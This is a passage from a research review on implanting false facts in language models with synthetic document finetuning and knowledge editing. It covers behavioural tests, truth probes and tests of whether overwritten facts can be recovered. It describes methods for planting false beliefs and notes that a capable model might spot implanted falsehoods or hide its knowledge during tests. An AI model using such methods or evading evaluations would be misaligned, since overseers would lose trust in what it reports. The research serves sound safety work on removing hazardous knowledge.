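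Cohen and colleagues' benchmark contains 5,000 edits, with test questions no more than two steps away from the edited fact. After an edit that gives the musician Prince another brother, a model should be able to state that brother's profession. It should also name the brother when a question refers to "the founder of Paisley Park Records" instead of Prince, and it should still know who Prince's mother was. They tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the fact itself but often failed to carry the change through to related facts, and the models made more logical errors after edits to well-known subjects. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best scores.

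The errors about well-known subjects are consistent with the retrieval account, in which the original fact causes them, but they could have another source. A model may have learned separately that Messi lives in Paris, and an edit to his team leaves that fact in place. An overwritten model might also set the oven to 450°F and still allow 35 minutes for the cake, because thousands of recipes give that time. The model would then be relying on the baking time it had learned, even if nothing remained of 350°F itself.

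Later work found the same weakness in other forms. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) concludes from several benchmarks that editing works less well on questions that require more reasoning steps. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examined whether a change spreads better between facts whose training gradients are similar. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that edited models that pass the standard tests can return to the original answer in some contexts. For two of the methods, this happened in over 70% of cases. Researchers were still looking for remedies in 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* appeared.

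### Questions that never mention the falsehood

Most of these benchmarks edit a single short statement. Slocum and colleagues implanted detailed stories and asked questions much further from the central claim. They used three kinds of test:

- In downstream tasks, the model does a piece of work that depends on the fact, such as writing the program for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe.
- In causal implications, it answers a question about a consequence of the fact, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment.
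- In Fermi estimates, it works out a rough figure from a chain of assumptions, such as a bakery's yearly maintenance budget.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then judged whether each answer fit the falsehood or the original fact better. The researchers compared four versions of Llama 3.3 70B: the unmodified model, one with the falsehood in its system prompt, one edited with AlphaEdit, and one trained with SDF. They also challenged the models in several ways. The paper reports the rates for each plausibility category only in graphs, so the table gives the direction of the results, not exact rates.

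| Test | AlphaEdit | System prompt | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | Rarely uses the falsehood | High use, except for egregious falsehoods | High use, except for egregious falsehoods |
| Causal implications and Fermi estimates | Rarely uses the falsehood | Uses the falsehood | Uses the falsehood |
| Warning that its training included something false | Belief fails | Belief drops sharply | Belief drops slightly |
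| Request to critique text based on the falsehood | Belief fails | Belief drops sharply | Belief holds, except for the least plausible falsehoods |
| Debate with an opposing model | Belief fails | Model often gives up the falsehood | Belief holds, except for some egregious falsehoods |

For events after the knowledge cutoff, the model often favoured the false version even before SDF. The researchers had chosen surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version, in which the event didn't happen, was often more believable. High scores in that category are therefore weak evidence of SDF's effect.

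The implanted falsehoods sometimes affected answers about distantly related subjects. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The training documents were all in English, but belief was just as strong when the researchers asked direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

The model given the falsehood in its system prompt used it in its work, its causal reasoning and its estimates, even though it still had the original fact in its weights. An SDF model that scores high on these indirect tests could also have the original fact intact, because a high score shows only that the falsehood guided the answer.

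The effects of SDF don't always spread this far, either. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in downstream tasks. The study measured attitudes, which may depend less on any one fact than the choice of an oven setting does. But the result matches what the researchers studying reward-seeking saw in their models, which stated their implanted beliefs but didn't always use them.

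### Challenging the belief

The SDF and prompted models respond differently when challenged, as a test about a Kansas vote shows. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues implanted the falsehood that it had passed by 52% to 48%. They then showed each model its own false account, described it as the work of another model with some false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with the account.

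The prompted model gave the real result, including that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. The SDF model made a confused objection about the ban that supposedly followed, but repeated the falsehood that the amendment had passed.

In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to persuade the model that its claim was false. SDF models often argued back and cited supporting details from the implanted story. However, Claude's arguments in the published Kansas debates are fairly weak. Claude objects that such a narrow margin shouldn't have had immediate legal effects, and never states the real result. A model could resist these arguments whether or not it still had the original fact.

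Evidence in the prompt had much more effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed, true account, SDF models' belief in the falsehood fell substantially. But a false account changed the untouched model's answers about as much for most kinds of falsehood, so the drop doesn't show that the search revived the original fact. Models seem to defer to an authoritative document whether it is true or false, and a model that had never learned the original fact would probably do the same.

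*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also warns that SDF beliefs, like other beliefs attributed to models, could be role-play or depend on the context. Slocum and colleagues tested the role-play possibility by instructing an ordinary model to pretend that a falsehood was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

They then put the models in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. A model that is only pretending has a reason to stop, since its developers trained it to avoid harm. For subtle falsehoods and for events before the knowledge cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model. This is decent evidence that, at least for those two categories, SDF does more than teach the model to play a role.

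### Longer reasoning

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether more time to think weakens an implanted belief. They used Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and six falsehoods, two from each category except events after the cutoff. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways:

- asking for up to 30 steps of thought
- asking for deeper and more rigorous analysis
- telling it to think aloud for anything from five seconds to a full working day
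- forcing it to reason for an exact number of tokens

Each time, they also asked the model to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other known facts. None of the four methods consistently weakened belief, and the results were similar in all three categories. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that.

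The model switched between the original fact and the falsehood in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. When it switched, it usually moved towards the original fact if the falsehood was egregious and towards the falsehood if it was more plausible. In the other traces, it kept to the claim it had adopted early on. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that a correction in maths problems helped most at the start of the reasoning.

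The distrust account predicts that more reasoning would give a model more grounds for rejecting the falsehood, and these results count against that prediction. Slocum and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that current training gives models no incentive to question their firmly held beliefs. Developers might change that to improve their models' judgment. The result also may not apply to newer models, because Qwen3-32B dates from 2025 and 1,200 tokens of reasoning is short by current standards.

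### Where the original fact surfaces

The gravity example is still the clearest sign that the model retained the original fact. The model used the false inverse-cube law when doing physics but rejected it in a critique, so the true law must have been available in some form, and the task determined which law the model used. This fits the retrieval account better than the idea that training replaced one law with the other.

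However, critique questions need their own control. They presuppose that the text contains a false belief, and the Kansas example shows that a model may then look for any error. Researchers should also ask an SDF model to critique text that states the true law. If the model objected to the inverse-square law as often as to the inverse-cube law, its criticism would be weak evidence that it could distinguish the true law from the false one.

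The original fact also appeared in Qwen3-32B's reasoning about cakes. Slocum and colleagues published a trace of nearly 1,000 tokens in which the model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. The trace alone can't show whether the 350°F figure came from pretraining or from synthetic documents that mention the usual advice in order to dispute it.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a similar split without using SDF. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model then wrote wrong answers to new questions in these subjects, but when it had to choose between options, it still gave the right answer a higher probability. Sun and colleagues had expected a similar result from a model trained on a false birthplace.

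In another experiment by the same team, the original fact may have influenced answers to unrelated questions. The team trained copies of the model to assert falsehoods about 12 facts, one per copy, and every copy stated its falsehood when asked. They used a truth probe to estimate how strongly each copy still favoured the original fact. On questions about other subjects, the copies that favoured it most also gave the most misaligned answers, meaning answers that conflict with how developers want a model to behave. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

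If the original fact caused that behaviour, its influence would extend far beyond its own topic. But a correlation across 12 facts can't show that it did. Training on a falsehood that is very implausible to the model might leave the original fact in place and also encourage misaligned answers, without the first causing the second. It also isn't clear that SDF would have the same effect, because this training used short questions and answers.

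### What the judges could have missed

In all these tests, Slocum and colleagues report the share of answers that fit the falsehood better than the original fact. They leave out answers that the judge found ambiguous, which can make the falsehood look more dominant than it is. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, if 50 fit the falsehood, 5 fit the original fact and 45 were ambiguous, the reported rate would be 50 out of 55, or 91%, although only half of all the answers clearly fit the falsehood.

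On downstream tasks, the judge is told to mark an answer as ambiguous if it both supports and contradicts a claim, unless its most important parts favour one side. In that case, the whole answer counts for that side. The implanted story specifies 450°F, frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla. A recipe that says 450°F but uses room-temperature butter and a teaspoon of vanilla would probably count as full belief in the falsehood, even though two of its three details match the original version.

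The tests also differed in how judges scored answers with no telltale detail, such as an answer about bakeries that never mentions a temperature. In the causal implications test, the judge's instructions generally count such an answer as belief in the original fact. This can exaggerate the original fact's influence, since any generic answer qualifies. In the Fermi test, the same kind of answer counts as ambiguous and is excluded.

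That second rule excludes the influence that most resembles the human effect. Students who blamed the fire on careless storage showed that they were relying on the paint and gas, even if they didn't name them. Similarly, a model might estimate a maintenance bill as if the ovens ran at 350°F, but the judge has to call its answer ambiguous unless it states "350°F" or another detail from the true version.

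The judges also graded the details in an estimate rather than the estimate itself. One of the subtle falsehoods is that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Slocum and colleagues asked three models to estimate the yearly tuition revenue from graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance in the northeastern United States. The SDF model cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited the invented effect but estimated $23 million. The model edited with AlphaEdit didn't use the falsehood and estimated $23.4 million.

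Each model gave only one answer, so the difference between $66 million and $23 million could be chance. But the prompted and edited models show that a model can mention a falsehood without changing its conclusion. SDF models also bring up the implanted topic somewhat more often than untouched models, even with the tag and the added web pages. Part of a high Fermi score may therefore reflect how often the model mentions the falsehood rather than how often it reasons from it.

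The grading would be fairly easy to improve. A judge could mark the temperature, baking time, butter and other details of an answer separately, and report mixed answers as their own category. For estimates, researchers could run each model many times and compare the figures. If the false temperature should raise a bakery's maintenance bill by a fifth, they could check whether the estimates rise by that much.

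### A ratio for residual influence

Even perfect grading wouldn't show where an answer came from. That takes the three-way comparison from the warehouse experiments, which gives a simple ratio when applied to models:

R = (p_overwritten − p_never taught) / (p_untouched − p_never taught)

Here p is the share of a model's answers, including unclear ones, that rely on the original fact. The untouched model is the model before overwriting. The never-taught model had the same training on the falsehood but never learned the original fact. R is 0 if the overwritten model relies on the original fact no more often than the never-taught model, and 1 if overwriting made no difference.

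Suppose, using invented numbers, that the overwritten model relies on the original fact in 30% of its inferences, the never-taught model appears to in 10%, and the untouched model does in 90%. The ratio is then (30 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.25, so a quarter of the original fact's influence remains. Without the never-taught model, a researcher would divide 30 by 90 and get 0.33. If the never-taught model had also scored 30%, no influence would remain, even though the overwritten model's answers would be the same.

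The formula also works with average counts. For students who read both a correction and signs of arson, Johnson and Seifert's 1993 results give (2.60 − 2.10) / (4.32 − 2.10), or about 0.23. This figure would be useful to compare with a model's, though there is no particular reason to expect them to match.

Estimating R precisely takes a fairly large number of questions. With 200 independent questions for each model, the 95% confidence interval in the invented example is roughly 0.16 to 0.34. With 50, it widens to about 0.07 to 0.43. R also becomes unreliable if the untouched model rarely uses the original fact, because the denominator is then small, so the questions should be ones where the fact normally matters.

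Researchers should also calculate R separately for each kind of question, because an average could hide large differences between them. For example, the gravity model might have an R near 0 for solving physics problems and near 1 for critiquing text.

### The missing control

No published study of overwriting appears to have put indirect questions to a control model that was never taught the original fact. Slocum and colleagues compared their trained models only with the untouched model. O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, come close to such a control, but their tests didn't measure inferences from a particular original fact.

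An example from Slocum and colleagues suggests why the control matters. In a side experiment, they trained models on synthetic conversations instead of documents. Their published sample conversation includes the claim that 450°F makes a cake rise evenly within 45 minutes, which is close to a normal baking time at 350°F. A model trained on such text might recommend 450°F for 45 minutes, which could easily look like residual influence. But a never-taught model trained on the same text would make the same recommendation, so R would subtract it.

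The closest existing comparison is with falsehoods about events after the knowledge cutoff, for which the model had learned no original fact. If original facts kept a lot of influence, falsehoods about earlier events should have done noticeably worse on the indirect tests. SDF worked well in both categories, which hints that original facts about earlier events keep only a modest influence. However, the two categories contain different events, and the falsehoods about later events were unusually believable to begin with.

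For a cleaner comparison, researchers could use two versions of a model, one whose pretraining ended just before an event and one whose pretraining ended just after it. They would implant the same false account of the event in both and ask both the same indirect questions. This would work only for recent events, which a model has usually learned less firmly than facts like the temperature for baking a cake.

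Researchers could use less compute by inventing the original fact as well. They would train a model on that fact, overwrite it with a falsehood, and compare the result with a copy trained only on the falsehood. They would know exactly what each model had learned. But a fact learned in fine-tuning may be easier to overwrite than one from pretraining, so this method could underestimate the remaining influence of real knowledge.

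For a well-known fact, the hardest decision would be how much to leave out of pretraining. If researchers removed every mention of 350°F but kept the baking times and the descriptions of burnt cakes, R would measure the influence of the temperature alone. R would also include the influence of this supporting evidence if they removed it too. The second measurement may matter more to developers, since a model that infers the right temperature from baking times is no safer than one that recalls it.

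## How models represent the two claims internally

A model that answers 450°F every time might still represent that figure differently from what it learned in pretraining. Researchers usually look for such a difference with truth probes. After SDF, standard probes mostly classify the falsehood as true and the original fact as false, except for the most implausible claims. A stricter kind of probe can still pick out most implanted falsehoods, but it isn't clear whether it detects disbelief or a side effect of the training documents.

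### Building a truth probe

When a model processes a statement, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Researchers record this list, h, at the statement's last token in one layer. They do this for a few hundred statements that they know to be true or false, then fit a linear probe:

p(true) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probe multiplies each number in h by a matching weight in w, sums the results and adds a constant b. The function σ turns this total into a probability. Fitting the probe changes only w and b, so the model stays the same. One can think of w as a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a statement lies along it.

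Wang and colleagues set w to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. They took the activations from a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the statements were 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. The probe classified simple statements about cities and the sizes of numbers with an average accuracy of 95%, so it had learned something more general than translation. Slocum and colleagues used logistic regression, which finds the w and b that best predict the labels. Their training questions asked which category something belongs to, for example, whether Líneas Aéreas La Urraca is a company or a plant.

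To test an implanted falsehood, both teams took a question with two options and made two versions of it, each ending with a different option as the answer. One version of the cake question would end with 350°F and the other with 450°F. Suppose, with invented numbers, that w·h + b is −1.5 for the first and 2 for the second. The probe then gives 350°F an 18% probability of being true and 450°F an 88% probability, even though 350°F is correct.

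### What standard probes find after SDF

Wang and colleagues found this reversal in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. The probes classified many of the original facts as false and many of the falsehoods as true. Slocum and colleagues counted a reversal only when the probe misclassified both statements. They found a high rate of reversals in Llama 3.3 70B for most falsehoods, but not for the most egregious ones.

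The probes gave similar results when the falsehood was only in the system prompt. Those models still had the original fact, so a reversed probe reading can't show that a model has lost it. When Slocum and colleagues warned the models that they had been trained on something false, the readings changed more in the prompted models than in the SDF models, as the models' answers had.

The probes classified the falsehoods as true less often when the statements were ordinary chat answers instead of multiple-choice options. With chat answers, they also classified many of the falsehoods as true in the untouched model, so they probably work less well on this format.

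Training a model to assert falsehoods doesn't always change how a probe scores them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe to score statements on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Scores for false claims that the historical figure would have believed rose by only 0.05. By comparison, training a model on bad medical advice, which can cause harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects, raised scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

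The reversals after SDF therefore suggest more than a habit of repeating the falsehood. However, Sturgeon and colleagues also found little change from system prompts, whereas Slocum and colleagues found a large one. This may be because Sturgeon and colleagues told the model to play a character, while Slocum and colleagues' prompts presented the falsehood as true.

### What a probe might be reading

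A truth probe may detect the answer the model would give rather than the correct answer, because the two usually match in ordinary training statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a reversed reading alone therefore doesn't show that a model has lost the truth. After overwriting, a probe might label the original fact false only because the model would no longer choose it. In that paper's experiments with a game that involves lying, probes fitted on honest answers still read the true answer in the middle layers and reversed only in later ones. Slocum and colleagues used layer 35 of 80, a middle layer, which makes their result somewhat more convincing.

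Sturgeon and colleagues also raise the possibility that probes track how coherent or likely a statement is. This is a particular problem for SDF, which directly trains the model to assign the false text a higher probability. The labels that a likelihood probe gives the two claims would reverse even if nothing else about the model's knowledge had changed.

The choice of layer can also make probe results misleading. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes in early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negative.

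Fine-tuning can also change the direction that separates true from false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the directions before and after training, and found a similarity of about 0.97 after the role-play training but only 0.58 after the bad medical advice, where 1 means identical. Slocum and colleagues fitted their probes to the edited models, which allows for such a change but can also hide it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends also applying one fixed probe to every version of a model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does this and reports how far the readings drift. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training on false facts also makes true and false statements harder to separate in general.

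Probe readings are weakly related to behaviour. When challenged on a false claim, the role-play models were more likely to defend it if its probe score was higher. They defended about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one above. The average correlation was only 0.21, so a reading for one claim is poor evidence of what the model will do with it. *Not One Belief* (2026) also cites work by Orgad and colleagues reporting that a model can represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one.

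### A probe trained to find implanted falsehoods

Standard probes test whether a falsehood resembles true statements in general. Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which they call adversarial probing, to see whether any linear probe could distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. They used SDF to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which the model had received no new training. They then trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic.

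Testing the probe on a new topic prevents it from succeeding by memorising the answers. If every implanted claim were false, the probe could also succeed by labelling anything from a synthetic document as false. Because 20 true facts were implanted in the same way, that rule would fail on half of the implanted topics.

The probe still detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the falsehoods it missed are "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge, meaning that no linear probe of this kind can separate them. A more complicated classifier might still find a difference.

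### Does detection mean disbelief?

The simplest explanation for these results is that the model still represents which claims are true. The same probe works on topics that SDF never touched, so it must detect something about truth in general. This explanation also fits the probe's failures on events after the model's knowledge cutoff, about which the model had no original facts, and on recent events, about which it had probably learned less than about basic science.

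Alternatively, the synthetic documents may leave a mark unrelated to disbelief. Slocum and colleagues looked for such a mark with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. They trained a simpler probe on all 60 topics and examined the 20 features most closely aligned with it. The table lists some of these, with positive numbers for features that push the probe towards "true".

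| What the feature responds to | Alignment with the probe |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and other unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| Hypothetical scenarios, such as a baseball thrown at near light speed | −0.26 |
| Things described as normal or typical | +0.34 |
| Labels such as "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
| Traditional or cautious choices | +0.31 |

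The first two features support the view that the model tracks the truth. The hypothetical feature also fits this view, since a model might represent 450°F as part of an imagined world in which cakes bake at that temperature. But the features for normal things and cautious choices suggest an effect of the documents, which often present the falsehood as surprising but true. A probe could learn to classify anything associated with surprise as false.

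The true implanted facts don't fully rule out the possibility that the probe relies on surprise, because the documents about them may have used fewer words expressing surprise than the documents about the false ones. The feature analysis doesn't rule it out either, because a feature can align with a probe without being what the probe uses to detect falsehoods.

Slocum and colleagues also repeated the test without the true implanted facts, so that the probe could use any sign of synthetic training. It then detected falsehoods about events before the cutoff more easily, although it still often classified two of the five as true. This shows that SDF leaves detectable marks. But the probe still missed all the falsehoods about later events, which is surprising if the marks alone are enough to detect a falsehood. This is modest evidence that detection depends partly on conflict with what the model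 already knew, but those falsehoods were also unusually believable, which could have outweighed any mark from the documents.

Two experiments would better distinguish these explanations. Researchers could implant surprising true facts, using documents with as many words expressing surprise as the false ones. If a probe then classified the true facts as false, it would be detecting the style of the documents. Researchers could also test a model that was never taught the hazardous knowledge. If a probe detected the falsehood just as easily there, the detection wouldn't be evidence of residual influence.

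### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

More recent work confirms that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations, even when the model processes text on other subjects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of ordinary web pages before and after fine-tuning. It covered 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them trained with SDF. The average change in activations was related to the subject of the training, even though the web pages weren't. An AI agent with access to this information identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with them.

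Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by always leaning towards it. When they undid this shift in three small models, all three became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Adding unrelated web text to training mostly removed the traces, but it also weakened belief in the falsehoods, especially in a small Llama model.

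For the stricter probe test, Slocum and colleagues left out the usual web pages when they implanted the 40 facts, to save compute, so that model probably had stronger marks than one trained in the usual way. The true implanted facts should cancel out marks that all the documents share, but not differences in style between documents about true facts and documents about false ones.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, found that the synthetic documents for five unrelated falsehoods share a mark, an invented expert named Dr Elena Rodriguez. She studies cake baking in one set and the chemistry of Roman concrete in another. For four of the falsehoods, she appears in 25% to 56% of the documents, and the trained models reproduce her name. Her name is unrelated to whether the claims are true, so a probe that relied on it would be detecting the source of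 the documents.

*Diff Mining* (2026) found similar traces by comparing the probabilities that models assign to words. In the cake model, the words whose probabilities changed most were clearly related to baking. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers have tested detection methods on different tasks, so it is hard to tell which method detects such traces best. The traces show what developers trained into the model, but not whether the original fact is still there.

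### What to expect for hazardous facts

Most hazardous facts are technical and fit with a lot of other science the model learned in pretraining, so the results for subtle falsehoods such as the Roman concrete claim are the most relevant. Standard probes usually classified these as true after SDF, but the stricter probe identified them as false. The only falsehoods it failed to detect were about events.

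If those results carry over, a model trained on falsehoods about a hazardous topic would usually represent them differently from its genuine knowledge. Falsehoods about obscure details that appeared in only a few papers might be an exception, since the model would have less knowledge that conflicts with them.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. Developers could write the documents in a plainer style, vary the invented experts and add more web text to reduce the marks the documents leave. The falsehood's conflict with the rest of chemistry or biology would be harder to remove. A more plausible falsehood would reduce that conflict, but the model would still have the knowledge that supports the true claim.

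Slocum and colleagues worry that a sufficiently intelligent model that knows about SDF could use even meaningless marks to infer that a claim may be false. Their experiments don't show that any current model does this. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, and use is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for a belief-like representation.

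Even if the stricter probe doesn't flag a falsehood, the model may still retain the true claim. The probe tests for a single difference between true and false statements that holds across many topics. The model could still link cakes to 350°F in a way specific to baking, which a probe trained on 59 other topics would not be expected to detect.

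## Whether the original fact can be recovered from the weights

An overwritten model can give the falsehood in every conversation and still contain the original fact. Researchers test for this by training the model briefly on related facts and measuring whether other facts come back. Most facts learned in pretraining did, even after the model had been trained on wrong answers. No published study appears to have run this test on a model overwritten with SDF, so the evidence about SDF is indirect.

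### What would count as removal

By Deeb and Roger's strict definition, unlearning has removed a fact only if nobody could tell from the weights whether the model came from a world where the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or one where it dates from 1949:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the true year Y is the number of bits the weights reveal about the year. Someone who considers 1948 and 1949 equally likely is missing one bit. If examining the weights let them guess correctly 90% of the time, the weights would contain about 0.53 bits of information about the year. If they could still do no better than 50%, the weights would contain none.

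Under this definition, a falsehood can still reveal information about the fact it overwrites. If the only possible answers are 1948 and 1949, and developers train the model to give the wrong one, the whole bit remains, because anyone who knows that the model's answer is false can infer the right one. With four possible answers, a confident wrong one rules out only itself, which reveals about 0.4 of the two bits needed to identify the right one. The problem hardly matters for a baking temperature, since ruling out 450°F leaves many other temperatures. To satisfy the definition exactly, developers would have to choose the falsehood without using the true answer.

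The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, so a model could meet it for every such fact and still work out other dangerous facts from the science it has learned.

### The retraining test

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, because that would take many models trained in many different worlds, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They divide the unlearned facts into two groups, retrain the model on the correct answers to one group, and test it on the other. The facts have to be independent. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man was released. If accuracy on the second group rises well above guessing, the model must already have contained those answers.

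A low score is weaker evidence, because if the model suppresses each fact in a different part of the network, restoring one group of facts may not restore the other.

Deeb and Roger used three sets of facts from pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions chosen so that none revealed the answer to another. A fourth set contained random birth years for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They compared three unlearning methods, including a simple form of overwriting called "random incorrect answer", which trains the model on one sentence for each wrong option in a question. In the Juan Carlos example, these sentences give 1971, 1973 and 1978 as the year he became king.

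The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the withheld facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The table gives the results for models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on knowledge they were meant to keep.

| Method | How it works | Recovery of pretraining facts | Recovery of invented birth years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Lowers the probability of the target text while training normally on other text | At least 88% | Under 35% |
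| RMU | Disrupts the activations that the target text produces | At least 88% | High |
| Random incorrect answer | Trains on every wrong option | At least 88% | Under 35% |

The random incorrect answer method also lowered accuracy less than the other two methods did before any retraining. More aggressive unlearning didn't prevent recovery. On the historical dates, RMU models still recovered most of their accuracy even when unlearning had badly damaged the knowledge they were meant to keep.

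Some of the recovered accuracy could come from guessing, since a model that picks one of four options at random scores 25%. Suppose the original model scores 75% and the unlearned model recovers to 66%, a recovery rate of 88%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to correct for guessing lowers the rate only slightly, to 41 out of 50, or 82%.

Training on every wrong option could also reveal the correct one by elimination. If a model has learned all three wrong years, retraining could teach it to pick the remaining option, which would look like recovery even if the original fact were gone. But this would also have worked on the birth years, where recovery was low, so it probably doesn't explain the 88%.

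### Why tests with invented facts look too good

For the birth years, a recovery rate under 35% is close to no recovery. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birth years, and its accuracy reached 31.2% at most. If the original model's accuracy was close to 100%, a model that retained none of the birth years would have a recovery rate of about 31%.

The wrong answers were equally isolated and contradictory in both cases, but the model had learned the original facts differently. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. This agrees with the older finding that fine-tuning adds only a thin wrapper to a model's existing abilities.

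Many unlearning studies use invented facts because researchers can be sure what the model knew beforehand. But a method can appear to erase knowledge when it has only undone a recent, shallow change. The same method might leave most hazardous knowledge from pretraining in place.

This comparison uses only one set of invented facts. In an earlier version of the paper, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared. They don't explain why a few repeated names had such a large effect.

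The test can detect hidden birth years, at least in one artificial case. Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to retain them by confining the original learning to the first half of the network and the unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birth years but was 82% on similar ones the model was meant to keep. Retraining brought accuracy on the hidden ones back up to 83%. So the low recovery in the main experiment probably means the facts were removed, although hiding each fact separately could produce the same result.

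### How far the result applies to SDF

The random incorrect answer method is a poor proxy for SDF. It gives the model short, contradictory statements with no explanation, while SDF gives it tens of thousands of varied documents that agree on one falsehood. O'Brien and colleagues' misinformation was also incoherent, and it didn't work. The 88% figure is therefore not an estimate of what would survive SDF, which produces much stronger belief in the falsehood.

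Training can strengthen a model's belief in a falsehood without weakening its storage of the truth. SDF and random incorrect answer both raise the probability of false text, but neither directly lowers the probability of the original fact. Gradient difference does lower it directly, yet retraining still recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on pretraining facts.

The retraining test would require many independent falsehoods in one model, but most SDF experiments implant one at a time. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per falsehood, and at that rate 100 falsehoods would take four million. The original facts would have to be ones the model learned in pretraining, for the reason the birth years illustrate.

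### Roger's proposed test

Roger proposed a related test in response to the first SDF results. Researchers would teach a model 100 falsehoods, train it to tell truth from falsehood using 50 of them, and then see whether it could also identify the other 50 as false. SDF would pass if the model couldn't. Roger thought the SDF models of the time would fail, as models trained on wrong answers had in his own study.

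Roger wants this test mainly because behavioural tests depend on a model revealing its knowledge, and a capable model might not do so if it detects that it is being tested. Training the model on correct answers directly pushes it to use whatever knowledge it has, and Roger expects a fairly small number of examples to be enough.

Fifty falsehoods would be enough to detect a large effect. If half of the test statements are true, a model that guesses on 50 of them will get 32 or more right only about 3% of the time. A score of 25 would be less conclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy would run from about 36% to 64%, so the model might still recognise a few of the falsehoods.

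The closest later result is Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe test, which identified most implanted falsehoods on topics outside the probe's training data but missed the most plausible ones. They trained only a simple classifier on the model's activations, while Roger's test would train the model itself. Retraining the model can do more than such a classifier, so Roger's test would probably also detect the falsehoods that the classifier detects, and it might detect those that the classifier misses. Roger's prediction therefore looks right for most technical falsehoods but remains open for recent events.

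However, a model could identify the falsehoods even if its weights no longer contained the truth, by detecting what it learned most recently. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six similar datasets, one after another. Simple classifiers could then predict from its activations, with about 90% accuracy, whether it had learned about a person or thing early or late. After further training, the model's own answers about when it had learned about something were about 80% accurate, even for names that this training hadn't covered.

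In Roger's test, such a model might label every recently learned claim as false. Researchers could prevent this by implanting true facts in the same way, as Slocum and colleagues did for their probes. Researchers should also ask the model for the original fact, because it may know that 450°F is wrong without knowing that the correct temperature is 350°F.

### Suppressed but intact knowledge

More recent studies have looked inside unlearned models for the difference between suppressing a fact and erasing it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of a target answer. They multiplied the neuron's activation by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation:

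A = h × ∂P/∂h

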